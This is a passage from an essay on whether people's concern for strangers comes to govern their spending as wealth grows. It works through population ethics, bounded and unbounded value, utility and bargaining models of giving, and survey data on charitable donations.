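Barnett replied that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satiated in any meaningful sense. People today are far richer than their ancestors, yet it is not obvious that they give away a larger fraction of their income. The commenter thought competition might favour people who want to accumulate resources, but these people would be fairly free to decide how to use their resources once the rush to acquire them was over. Barnett expected the future to be more like the past.

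People have spent much of the wealth gained since their ancestors' time on food, warmth, medicine and living space, which are the absolute needs that Keynes expected growth to satisfy. Because these needs were still unmet, the fact that people kept spending on themselves is weak evidence of what they would do with a trillion times as much wealth.

Still, history is some evidence against the commenter. A king in 1700 might well have thought he had nearly everything money could buy, but he could not have bought antibiotics or a flight to another continent at any price. Later inventions gave people new things to want for themselves. Forethought raises the possibility that better technology will again create more ways to spend money on oneself.

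The two sides were also discussing a slightly different question from the one in the four-step argument. Barnett's prediction is about ordinary consumers, most of whom, he says, have no interest in changing their preferences through philosophical reflection. The argument is about what they would want if they did reflect. A man might keep buying himself new luxuries for a million years and still agree, if he thought about it, that he had stopped getting much out of them long ago.

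## When impartial aims keep growing

A woman's concern for strangers can keep growing even if her wants for her own life level off. This is true even if the strangers are much like her and none of them could use more than a modest fortune.

Suppose that no life can contain more than some amount of welfare W, however much anyone spends on it. Then n lives contain at most nW in total, and this maximum has no limit because n can always be larger. If every life reaches at least half of W, the total is at least nW/2, so it grows without limit as n does.

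On the levelling-off curve from the previous section, $10 million gave one woman a score of 0.993 out of 1, so a trillion dollars would hardly help her further. But a trillion dollars would give 100,000 women like her $10 million each, and their scores would add up to about 99,300. Two trillion would help 200,000 women and double the total. Someone who cares about the total could therefore use any amount of money.

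Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² similar lives in simulation.

### Three assumptions about adding lives

People with limited wants can thus be the objects of an unlimited concern. Whether a particular person's impartial concern is unlimited depends on how they value populations. The arithmetic above makes three assumptions:

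1. Creating a new life that goes well is a gain.
2. The value of a population is a sum, with one term for each life.
3. No life's term shrinks because there are more lives.

Tarsney and Thomas call a theory *additive* if it applies some function f to each person's welfare and adds up the results:

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ).

Total utilitarianism uses welfare itself, so f(w) = w. Critical-level theories subtract a constant c from each person's welfare, so a new life is a gain only if its welfare is above c. Prioritarian theories use a curve that flattens as welfare rises, so helping people who are badly off matters more. None of these theories limits the sum, because as long as some possible lives count as gains, twice as many of them are worth twice as much.

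A sum can still have a limit if its terms shrink. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a theory by Asheim and Zuber that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If that fraction is 90 per cent and everyone has a welfare of 100, the terms are 90, 81, 72.9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 900, and the first hundred people bring it to about 899.98.

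### Why Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the matter

Harsanyi's theorem, under which moral preferences amount to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, supports the assumption that the value of lives can be added together. But the sum covers a fixed list of people. If a town of a thousand people has to choose between a park and a clinic, and everyone has equal weight, total and average utility rank the options the same way, because the average is the total divided by a thousand. The two rankings can disagree only if the choice affects how many people there are. The theorem does not cover such choices, since it assumes that each person has a utility in every outcome, and somebody who is never born has none. Harsanyi was one of the few defenders of ranking outcomes by average utility.

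Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare can require different choices. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise all of them to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. By total welfare, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. By average welfare, helping the existing people is better however many we could create, because adding people at 1.5 could never bring the average above 1.5.

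### Impartial aims that level off

An impartial person can reject any of the three assumptions. One way is to want everyone to have enough, an idea that Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp have defended in different versions. Such a person might add up how far each individual falls below some threshold. The best possible total is zero, which a society could reach with finite resources.

The usual objection is that benefits above the threshold then have no value. If "enough" means a decent life on a modest income, making billions of decent lives wonderful is no improvement. Counting only shortfalls also makes extinction as good as utopia, since nobody falls short in an empty universe. We could avoid this by treating each new person who has enough as a gain, but then the aim would be for as many people as possible to have enough, which has no limit.

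A second possibility is to care only about people who will exist anyway. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey, describes *person-affecting* views as denying that we have reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. If eight billion people will exist whatever we do, and none can have welfare above W, their total welfare cannot exceed eight billion times W.

The standard objection to caring only about people who will exist either way comes from Parfit's work. Suppose a policy makes life slightly better for three generations and much worse for later ones. The policy also affects who marries whom and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without it. The policy has made none of these people worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it is hard for someone who holds this view to explain what is wrong with it.

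Average welfare also levels off, because an average cannot exceed W if no individual's welfare can. If one person's welfare could grow without limit, the average could too. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, object to judging worlds by average welfare. They imagine a happy professor in a rich country today and suppose that the only other person who ever lives is very slightly happier. Adding the professor lowers the average and so makes the world worse by this measure, although the professor has an excellent life and harms nobody.

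The total view, by contrast, can favor a larger, poorer population. If we split the trillion dollars among a million women instead of 100,000, each would have only $1 million and a score of 0.39, but the total would rise from about 99,300 to about 393,000. Parfit called the extreme version of this problem the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* objects that the total view lets mass poverty substitute for quality of life.

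*Variable-value* views are a compromise between the total and the average. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the common thought that an increase in population has more value when the population is small. On the simplest views of this kind, including one that Ng discussed under the name "Theory X", the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises towards a ceiling. For example, we could let

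V = average welfare × n / (n + K), with K equal to ten billion.

If average welfare is 100, a population of ten billion has a value of 50 and a population of ninety billion has a value of 90, but no population is large enough to have a value of 100.

Spears and Stefánsson argue that these views escape the Repugnant Conclusion only in its most general form. The formula above gives a simple version of their argument, because a new person improves the world only if their welfare is higher than V. If everyone else has a welfare of 100, adding a happy professor at 80 improves the world only while there are fewer than 40 billion people. To keep the professor from making things worse in a future of 10²⁰ people, we would have to raise K to at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹. But with K that large, the formula almost agrees with total welfare for any population of a familiar size, and it ranks two trillion people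 at 1 above ten billion people at 100.

Spears and Stefánsson do not think that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they address people who reject total utilitarianism only because it implies that conclusion. Those people would find little relief in a variable-value view. The result also matters for satiability, because a view with such a large K still has a limit, but only a civilisation of astronomical size could get near it.

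### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Whether an aim with a limit levels off in practice also depends on what else exists. Suppose someone cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives anywhere, and a trillion others have an average welfare of 40. Adding a million people at 90 raises the average by about 0.00005, and adding two million raises it by about 0.0001. The gain is nearly proportional to the number of new people, as it would be on an additive view.

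Tarsney and Thomas prove that this happens in general. Given enough people or animals whom our choice does not affect, both the average view and variable-value views agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare of those others. They argue that this background population is at least much larger than the present human population. It would have to be far larger to have the same effect on a future with 10³² lives, and that would probably require life on a great many other planets.

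Moorhouse and MacAskill think such life probably exists, because on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole. They use this to answer anyone who hopes that a limit on value would make the future easy to get right. If the limit applies to the value of the entire universe, our whole civilisation can change that value only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Someone with this bounded view would therefore rank the futures open to us much as someone with a linear view would.

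Suppose, for example, that we measure value by the number of star systems with flourishing societies. Assume that in our best feasible future, all 10²² star systems within reach have them. We score that future as 1 and extinction as 0. The table gives the score of a future in which only one star system flourishes.

| Value of V flourishing star systems | Nothing of value elsewhere | 10³⁰ flourishing star systems elsewhere |
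|---|---|---|
| V (no limit) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |
| V / (V + 1) | 0.5 | about 10⁻²² |
| 1 − e^(−V) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The second row supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply. If we are alone, one star system gets us halfway to the best feasible future. If there are 10³⁰ others elsewhere, the same curve is almost straight over the part we can affect, and one star system adds almost nothing by comparison.

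The last row is an exception. On this curve, each further star system removes about 63 per cent of the remaining shortfall, however many there are already. Our whole future would make a minute difference to the value of the universe, but one star system would still provide most of that difference. So the reply requires a large universe, a smooth limit and a curve that straightens out as value accumulates.

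Someone with the exceptional curve would have strange attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin toss would add 10²² flourishing star systems on heads and destroy one on tails. They would refuse the toss even if 10³⁰ such systems already existed, because losing one would lower their utility by more than gaining any number could raise it. Spears and Stefánsson describe a similar result about money that the economist Matthew Rabin proved. If someone who maximises expected utility always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, however large.

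### A limit on the difference we make

Another way to keep the limit relevant is to apply it only to the difference that civilisation from Earth makes, ignoring what happens elsewhere. If the limit is low enough, we could get close to it with a small share of the resources within reach. The future might still be hard to get right, though, if we counted goods and bads separately.

Caring about a bounded difference conflicts with a principle called *stochastic dominance*. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Someone who cares about a bounded difference may choose the dominated gamble, even though the dominant one seems obviously better.

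Suppose a distant civilisation will produce either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal chances. We have a safe option, which adds 9 units whatever the civilisation does, and a risky option, which adds 20 units if it produces nothing and none if it produces 10. The universe will contain 9 or 19 units if we take the safe option, and 10 or 20 if we take the risky one, with equal chances in each case. The risky option is clearly better for the universe. But if we count only our own contribution, and only up to 10 units, the safe option has an expected value of 9 and the risky one has an expected value of 5.

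A person who chose the safe option would give up a better universe to make their own contribution more reliable. It is doubtful that this aim is still purely impartial.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Unbounded value also leads to trouble with risk. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to swap that for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces your chance by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

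Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It can be *timid*, so that sometimes no increase in the prize, however great, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. It can be *reckless*, so that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any finite good for certain. Or it can be non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Someone who ranks prospects by expected value is reckless exactly when they put no upper limit on value.

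An agent with a linear impartial aim would therefore take reckless gambles. Suppose the common-sense utopia is confined to our solar system. By a linear standard, it is worth at most about 10⁻²² of the best feasible future, so a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is around 10¹⁷ times as good. The problem also arises without tiny probabilities, since the agent would give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10 per cent chance of one twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

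Beckstead and Thomas point out two further problems with recklessness. Given some weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite value for certain. The second problem involves the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible outcome has finite value. Whatever a reckless person won, they would want to exchange it for another turn.

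Timidity is no easier to accept. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit on how good extra years could be. You can choose between two bets on a coin flip. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a timid view, you would have to choose the first, because the extra happy years would matter less than the extra second of misery.

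A limit on the value of the universe also makes the value of our actions depend oddly on distant events. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would have only trivial value. Timid people make long-shot bets too. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the inhabitants of a utopia have good but not conclusive evidence that their history was equally happy. If it was, the world is already near the limit and they can hardly improve it. So on a bounded view, an action that helps a few people only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about the past is true may be better than one that helps everyone only if the theory is false.

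The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), responds to the paradox by arguing that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that we can then do without it. We would then not have to choose between timidity and recklessness. But the scale from extinction to the best feasible future uses gambles to define how much any future is worth. If we cannot rely on such gambles when the stakes are enormous, it is unclear what it means to say that a common-sense utopia achieves only 10⁻²² of what is possible.

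### How much to trust the common-sense utopia

For many people, the common-sense utopia will be the most persuasive reason to think that value has a limit. It is hard to believe that such a happy and peaceful world achieves almost none of what matters, or that it would be right to risk it for a slim chance of something bigger. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but still think most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy.

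We have some reason to distrust the intuition. Beckstead and Thomas note that very large payoffs are hard to comprehend, and Forethought cites evidence that the amount people will pay for charitable projects often varies little with the projects' scale. Someone who cannot picture the difference between one flourishing star system and 10²² of them may feel that the first is nearly as good only because both feel very good. But the same difficulty makes it hard to trust anyone's feeling that more is always better at that scale, while the intuition about utopia at least concerns a society we can imagine.

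A person who is unsure which view is right might weight each one by how likely it seems. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that under this approach, the total and critical-level views increasingly determine the choice as the number of lives at stake grows, even for someone who thinks those views are unlikely to be true. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that this approach makes a person reckless if they give any credence at all to a reckless view. So someone who finds recklessness unacceptable also has a reason to reject this approach to moral uncertainty.

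The argument's second step therefore needs more than impartiality. The principle of giving equal weight to equal interests covers how to treat the people who exist, but not whether the world is better with more of them. A woman who wants nobody anywhere to live in poverty, and who cares no more about her compatriots than about anyone else, is entirely impartial. If that is her only concern for others, a finite amount of resources could satisfy it.

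## How the two parts combine as wealth grows

The argument's third step is about a person whose wants for themselves level off but whose concern for others does not. Whether that concern comes to determine how the person uses their wealth depends on how the two combine, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them.

Let x be what a woman spends on herself and y what she spends on strangers, in dollars. Quasilinear utility gives her

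U = f(x) + ky,

where f is a curve that flattens as x rises, and k is the value to her of one more dollar spent on strangers. Because her concern for strangers is linear, k stays the same however much they already have.

### The spending rule

If she moves a dollar from the strangers to herself, she gains f′(x), the slope of her own curve at that point, and loses k. The move makes sense as long as f′(x) is greater than k. Since the slope falls as she spends more on herself, she should stop at the level x* where

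f′(x*) = k.

Below x* she spends everything on herself. Above it, every further dollar goes to strangers, and her spending on herself never rises again.

Suppose f(x) = √x and k = 0.025. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which equals 0.025 when √x is 20, so x* is $400. If she has $300, she keeps it all. If she has $1,000, she gives away $600, and if she has $1 million, she gives away all but 0.04 per cent.

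Now suppose f(x) = ln x and k = 10⁻⁹. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so x* is $1 billion. With $100,000 to spend, she values another dollar for herself 10,000 times as much as another dollar for strangers, so she gives nothing. Her friends would see no sign that she cared about strangers. But if she inherited $100 billion, she would keep $1 billion and give away the other 99 per cent.

### How small the weight can be

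Any positive k produces a threshold, but the threshold rises as k shrinks and might be higher than the wealth anybody could ever have. How fast it rises depends on the shape of f. This could be a problem for the argument, which is supposed to work however small a person's concern for strangers is.

| Value of x dollars to oneself | Threshold x* | Effect of making k a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
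| Hard ceiling, min(x, T) | T (if k is below 1) | None |
| Asymptote, 1 − e^(−x/c) | c × ln(1/(ck)) | x* rises by about 14c |
| Logarithm, ln x | 1/k | x* is a million times higher |
| Square root, √x | 1/(4k²) | x* is a trillion times higher |

With c at $2 million, as in the earlier example of a woman spending money on herself, making k a million times smaller raises the asymptotic threshold by only about $28 million. Someone whose own wants are satiable can therefore place almost arbitrarily little weight on strangers without raising the threshold much. The weight matters much more when f(x) = √x. If we measure x and y in star systems instead of dollars, a person with this f and a k below 5 × 10⁻¹² would want to keep all 10²² star systems in the affectable universe.

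### When concern for others levels off too

The impartial part does not have to be linear to take over. In an appendix to its paper on moral public goods, Forethought uses a more general form,

U = x^a + k·g^b,

where g is spending on a good that many people value, and a and b lie between 0 and 1. Both terms now flatten, and a smaller exponent means that a term flattens faster. The woman divides her money so that the last dollar does equally well on either side:

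a·x^(a−1) = k·b·g^(b−1).

Solving for x gives

x = C × g^((1−b)/(1−a)), where C = (a/(kb))^(1/(1−a)).

If b is larger than a, the power of g is below 1. As her wealth grows, her spending on herself (x) keeps growing, but more slowly than her spending on others (g), so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. If a is larger than b, the share spent on others shrinks towards zero instead. If a and b are equal, x is a fixed multiple of g at every level of wealth.

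If a = ½, b = ¾ and k = 0.01, the agent's spending on herself, x, is about 4,444 times the square root of her spending on others, g. With around $450,000, she spends 2 per cent on others. She reaches an even split at about $40 million, and with a trillion dollars she spends less than half of 1 per cent on herself. If k is 0.001 instead, she still spends nearly everything on others once she is rich enough, but she reaches an even split only at about $400 billion.

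The weight k therefore only determines when the shift happens, provided that the exponents differ. "When" can be very late, though. The two amounts are equal at

x = g = (a/(kb))^(1/(b−a)),

which grows explosively as the exponents get closer together. With a = 0.5, b = 0.55 and k = 0.01, it is about 10³⁹ dollars. So it isn't enough that concern for others flattens a little more slowly than concern for oneself. Someone who relies on the comparison of exponents needs a clear gap between them, as there is between a satiable want and a linear one.

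When the exponents are equal, the weight affects how the woman divides her spending at every level of wealth. With both exponents at ½ and k = 0.1, she spends 100 times as much on herself as on others, however rich she becomes.

### Two wants that never level off

The weight matters even more if a person has two linear wants. Suppose the exponents in the general formula are equal and k = ½, so the weaker want has half the weight of the other. The weaker want gets a fifth of the spending when the exponent is ½, about a thousandth when it is 0.9, and nothing when it is 1, which makes both wants linear.

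Forethought has an example with three goods:

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is spending on "basics" such as food, shelter and luxuries. Spending on an idiosyncratic good, such as simulations of oneself or the spread of one's own culture, is y. Spending on a shared good, which everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, is g. Someone with this utility function who controlled $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on the idiosyncratic good. The shared good would get nothing, since its weight is one five-billionth of the idiosyncratic good's.

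The result would be the same if the two weights differed by only 1 per cent. So if the man with a slight wish for more shrines to himself also has a slight concern for strangers, and both are linear, he spends almost everything he owns on whichever is stronger.

### Christiano's dilemma

In each of these models, a person trades their own good against other people's at a definite rate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that no rate fits how people behave.

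Christiano says that, in round numbers, people either weigh themselves more than 10 million times as heavily as a stranger or less than 1 per cent as heavily as everyone else put together. Suppose a woman cares R times as much about herself as about a stranger. There are about eight billion strangers, so together they matter 8 billion/R times as much to her as she does. If R is more than 10 million, Christiano says, it makes no sense for her to donate to almost anything, because no recipient values the money 10 million times as much as she does. If R is less than 10 million, everyone else together matters at least 800 times as much to her as she does. She should then be glad to give up her whole future to make everyone else's life a little better, and would become radically more altruistic if she came into great power.

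Ordinary donations make the second option even more extreme. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who lives on $500 a year as for someone who lives on $50,000. If the richer person donates to the poorer one purely for the good it does, the donor's R must be no more than 100. Humanity then matters at least 80 million times as much to the donor as their own life does.

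The woman with f(x) = ln x and k = 10⁻⁹ is an example of the second option. At her threshold, she spends $1 billion on herself, which adds ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, to her utility. An extra $21 billion for strangers would add slightly more, so she would cut her own spending to $1 if that got them the money. If she had only $100,000, she would give them nothing.

The third step of the argument in effect accepts the second option. Christiano thinks that neither option describes people well, since they care a lot about themselves and those close to them but still willingly give small amounts to strangers. He generally prefers to think of an altruistic faction within a person that controls some percentage of the person's resources. For one person at one time, he notes, we can translate between this description and an exchange rate. If a man gives away 1 per cent of his income, we can say that his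 altruistic faction controls 1 per cent of it, or work out an exchange rate at which 1 per cent is the right amount to give. The two descriptions imply different amounts of giving when his income changes or helping people becomes cheaper.

Christiano adds that factions do not explain everything. A single donation makes almost no difference to world poverty, and he thinks people give anyway for much the same reason they chip in for a local park: they want the whole project to succeed and are willing to pay for a small part of it.

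Someone could agree that the second option describes people today poorly and still expect them to accept it after reflection, which is all the four-step argument requires. But we cannot conclude that they would accept it just by assuming that people would spend larger sums the way they spend money now.

### Strict priority and fixed shares

A man could give his own good strict priority over other people's, so that he helps strangers only if doing so makes his own life no worse. Whether he gives anything then depends on whether a finite amount of money can fully meet his wants. If $10 million meets them fully, he spends that much on himself and gives away the rest, as he would with quasilinear utility. If no amount meets them fully and each extra dollar still helps him very slightly, he gives strangers nothing, however rich he becomes.

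Hardly anyone gives their own wants strict priority over their concern for others. People give money to charity that they could have spent on a coffee for themselves. Strict priority would also make people absurdly cautious, since they would refuse to accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of a headache to save a million lives. Such preferences violate the continuity condition of expected utility theory, so the scale from extinction to the best feasible future cannot represent them.

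Fixed budget shares are more realistic. Suppose a man always spends 99 per cent of his money on himself and 1 per cent on strangers. He behaves as if he were maximising

U = 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y,

which economists call a Cobb–Douglas utility function. With a trillion stars, he would use 990 billion for himself. He would never reach a point at which the impartial aim governs, because in this formula the value of helping others flattens just as fast as the value of helping himself. Forethought considers fixed shares a good match for how people typically divide their money today, because people who learn that some charities do enormous good per dollar very rarely move spending from themselves to those charities.

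In *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality*, Margolis lets the share of resources a person spends on others vary. He gives each person a selfish self and a group-oriented self. According to Sugden's *Reciprocity* (1984), each self has its own utility function, and the person divides resources between the two according to some notion of fair shares. Crawl Across the Ocean's *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010) quotes Margolis's rule. People give more weight to their own interests as the share they have already spent unselfishly grows. They also act more unselfishly when the next dollar would do more good for the group relative to what it would do for them. Margolis thought evolution could sustain this limited altruism more easily than unlimited altruism, because selfish people would find it harder to exploit someone who kept track of past sacrifices.

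On this model, richer people give away a larger proportion of their wealth, since an extra dollar benefits them less. Whether the proportion approaches 100 per cent depends on how steeply the weight on self-interest rises as they give more. If it rises gently, a rich enough person will give away nearly everything. If it grows without limit as giving nears a tenth of income, the person will never give more than a tenth, so long as they still benefit from spending on themselves. Margolis's rule is thus compatible with the argument's third step but does not imply it.

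### Two factions that bargain

A person's selfish and impartial sides might also settle on something like a negotiated agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, develop a model of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as negotiators and apply John Nash's solution, the standard one in bargaining theory. We can use the same mathematics with the selfish and impartial sides in place of the theories.

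Each faction has a *disagreement point*, d, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The Nash solution is the option that maximises the product of the factions' gains over their disagreement points:

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p).

The exponent p is the selfish faction's bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's credence in each theory as its exponent.

Suppose the two factions have W units of resources to divide, and that each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The impartial faction's utility is linear in resources, so if the selfish faction keeps x units, the impartial faction's utility is W − x. If the factions have equal power, the solution maximises u(x) × (W − x), where u is the selfish faction's utility function.

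If the selfish faction is also linear, the product is x(W − x), which is largest at x = W/2, so each faction gets half. If the selfish faction has a hard ceiling at T, extra units beyond T add nothing to its side of the product and reduce the other side. It therefore keeps T, or half of W if that is less. If it values x units at ln(1 + x), the maximum is where

W − x = (1 + x) ln(1 + x).

For W = 10²², this gives an x of about 2.1 × 10²⁰, or roughly 2 per cent of the total.

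The table adds the square root and shows what happens if the selfish faction has 99 per cent of the bargaining power. T is far smaller than W.

| Selfish faction's value for x units | Kept from 10²² units with equal power | Kept with 99 per cent of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 50 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Square root, √x | 33 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + x) | 2 per cent | 66 per cent |
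| Hard ceiling, min(x, T) | T units | T units |

Under quasilinear utility, which adds the two parts together, someone with a square-root or logarithmic want keeps a fixed amount for themselves and gives away the rest. When the parts bargain, a square-root faction instead keeps a third of the total, however large it grows, and a logarithmic faction's share falls very slowly, from about 8 per cent of a million units to 2 per cent of 10²². If the impartial faction is weak, a logarithmic selfish faction keeps most of the affectable universe. The third step is therefore safe under bargaining only if the person's own wants are satiable in the strict sense, and it is not enough that each further unit adds less than the one before.

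The weight k does not affect the outcome here, because multiplying one faction's utility by a constant multiplies the whole product by that constant and does not change which option is best. How much the impartial faction cares affects the outcome only if it affects that faction's bargaining power.

The outcome also depends on the disagreement point, which is what would happen without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what this point should be. One possibility they suggest is that a random draw would put one side in charge. If each faction has an even chance, the logarithmic faction still keeps about 2 per cent of 10²² units. But if the selfish faction would control everything without a deal, a linear or logarithmic selfish faction would keep everything, because it could only lose from an agreement.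 A selfish faction with a hard ceiling would lose nothing by giving up whatever it could not use.

The result also depends on how many decisions the factions settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of extinction or to support homeless people. Under each theory, a different choice matters a great deal and the other matters only slightly. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each one, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the choice that matters less under it, and the value is 9 out of a possible 10 under both.

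The same would be true of a person's own life and distant galaxies. If the factions bargained over the two separately, each might get half of both. If they bargained over everything together, the selfish faction could get nearly all of the household budget and the impartial faction nearly all of the galaxies, which is close to what the third step predicts. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version of internal bargaining that first gives each inner agent resources in proportion to the person's credence in its theory. A selfish faction that began with 99 per cent of the galaxies but had little use for them could trade most of them for slightly more comfort at home.

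Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse approach to moral uncertainty than at least one version of maximising expected value. One reason is that a Nash bargainer with two linear theories is indifferent between splitting a charitable budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it, whereas people who like to split their donations would usually not be happy with the coin. Nash bargaining also violates the independence condition of expected utility theory. If a person's two sides bargain this way, the gambles that define the scale from extinction to the best feasible future may not give that person a consistent ranking.

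### What behaviour would tell the models apart

Under quasilinear utility, a person gives nothing until his spending on himself reaches a threshold, then gives away everything beyond it. A man who gives away 1 per cent of his income must already have passed that threshold, so the model predicts that he will give away all of any raise. This prediction is easy to check and usually false, since most people who donate a little would spend most of a raise on themselves.

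We could make the model consistent with ordinary giving by adding a third term for a satiable want to do one's share, which a few hundred dollars a year might satisfy. But his present donations could then come entirely from this want, and k might be tiny or zero. We couldn't infer anything about k from those donations, so ordinary giving would no longer be evidence for the model.

The models also predict different outcomes if a dollar comes to help strangers as much as ten dollars did before.

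| Model | Share of a very large windfall that goes to others | Effect of a tenfold fall in the cost of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear, with ln x and k = 10⁻⁹ | Everything above $1 billion | The threshold falls to $100 million |
| Equal exponents of ½, with k = 0.1 | About 1 per cent | The share rises from 1 to 9 per cent |
| Fixed shares of 99 and 1 per cent | 1 per cent | None |
| Strict priority for oneself | Nothing until own wants are fully met, then everything | None |
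| Nash bargaining, with a selfish ceiling at T | Everything above T | None |

The second and third models predict the same effect from a change in wealth but different effects from a change in cost, so we could not tell them apart by watching people get richer. Bargaining and fixed shares predict the same effect from a change in cost, but their predictions may differ when wealth changes. To distinguish all five models, we would need to vary both wealth and cost.

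Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007), in *Altruism in Experiments*, report that people's altruistic choices in experiments respond to prices in the same regular way as their choices of goods for themselves. That counts against the idea that altruism is too erratic to model, but it does not rule out fixed shares. A man who always spends $500 a year on strangers buys them ten times as much help when the cost falls to a tenth, which is a regular response to price. The test of fixed shares is whether he also changes the $500. Forethought observes that donors rarely change how much they give when they learn about unusually effective charities, which favours fixed shares. But participants in an experiment are told the price, while ordinary donors may never compare what different charities achieve, or may not believe the comparisons.

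Another test is how people react to others' donations. Suppose a billionaire pays for half of the mosquito nets a region needs. If another donor's concern for the region is linear, a further net is worth as much to her as before, so she gives the same amount. If her concern levels off, she has less reason to give. Sugden shows that when many people of the second kind fund the same good, and each takes the others' gifts as given, an increase in one person's gift leads the others together to cut theirs by almost as much. For this reason, Sugden doubts that such people are typical donors, and proposes instead that people feel obliged not to free-ride when others contribute. Someone who follows that principle may give more when others do, in which case their donations would be a poor guide to how much they care about the result.

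Crawl Across the Ocean describes an experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates. Researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others, but kept the payoffs the same. The name affected cooperation far more than people who were asked to predict the players' behaviour had expected. A single utility function over payoffs does not explain this. The result fits more naturally with two selves, if the name influences which one chooses, though the players may also have taken the name as a clue to what their partners would do.

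None of these tests can show that a person's k is zero. If the person's want for themselves is logarithmic and k is 10⁻¹⁵, the threshold is a quadrillion dollars, more than anyone has ever had.

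## How large the impartial part is in people today

If people's wants for themselves level off sooner than their concern for others, they should give away a growing share of their income as they get richer. If they instead divide their money in fixed shares, the percentage they give should be the same at every income. We can't test either prediction at the scale of galaxies, but we can compare people whose incomes range from a few thousand dollars a year to over a billion.

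### Giving across the income range

Across roughly the bottom 99 per cent of incomes, Americans give away nearly the same share of their income. *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) used a survey of 10,665 households, interviewed every other year from 2000 to 2016. Priday writes in EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020) that average giving was between 1.44 and 2.01 per cent of income in every income group.

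Earlier researchers often found a U-shape in giving, in which the poorest give the largest share of their income and people in the middle the smallest. Priday attributes this pattern to outliers. Before adjustment for them, households with incomes up to $11,200 gave over 33 per cent of their income on average, against 1.84 per cent for everyone else. But some of these low-income households were not poor. A retired woman with $2 million in savings and an income of $5,000 can give away her whole income without noticing much difference.

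Comparing a household with itself in an earlier year better shows how becoming richer affects giving. When a household's income rises from $60,000 to $70,000, it gives about 26 per cent more, so a household that was giving 1.8 per cent of its income would then give about 1.9 per cent. Giving probably doesn't keep outpacing income by that much, because a household whose income rose tenfold would then roughly triple its share, and shares are flat across income groups.

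The survey included only two observations of households with incomes above $2 million. For this group Priday used less detailed tax statistics, in which the share of income given does rise. Households making $2 million to $5 million gave 3.44 per cent, and those making $10 million or more gave about 8.6 per cent. Some of them may have had one exceptional year, since a founder who sells a company can receive most of their lifetime income and make most of their lifetime gifts in the same year.

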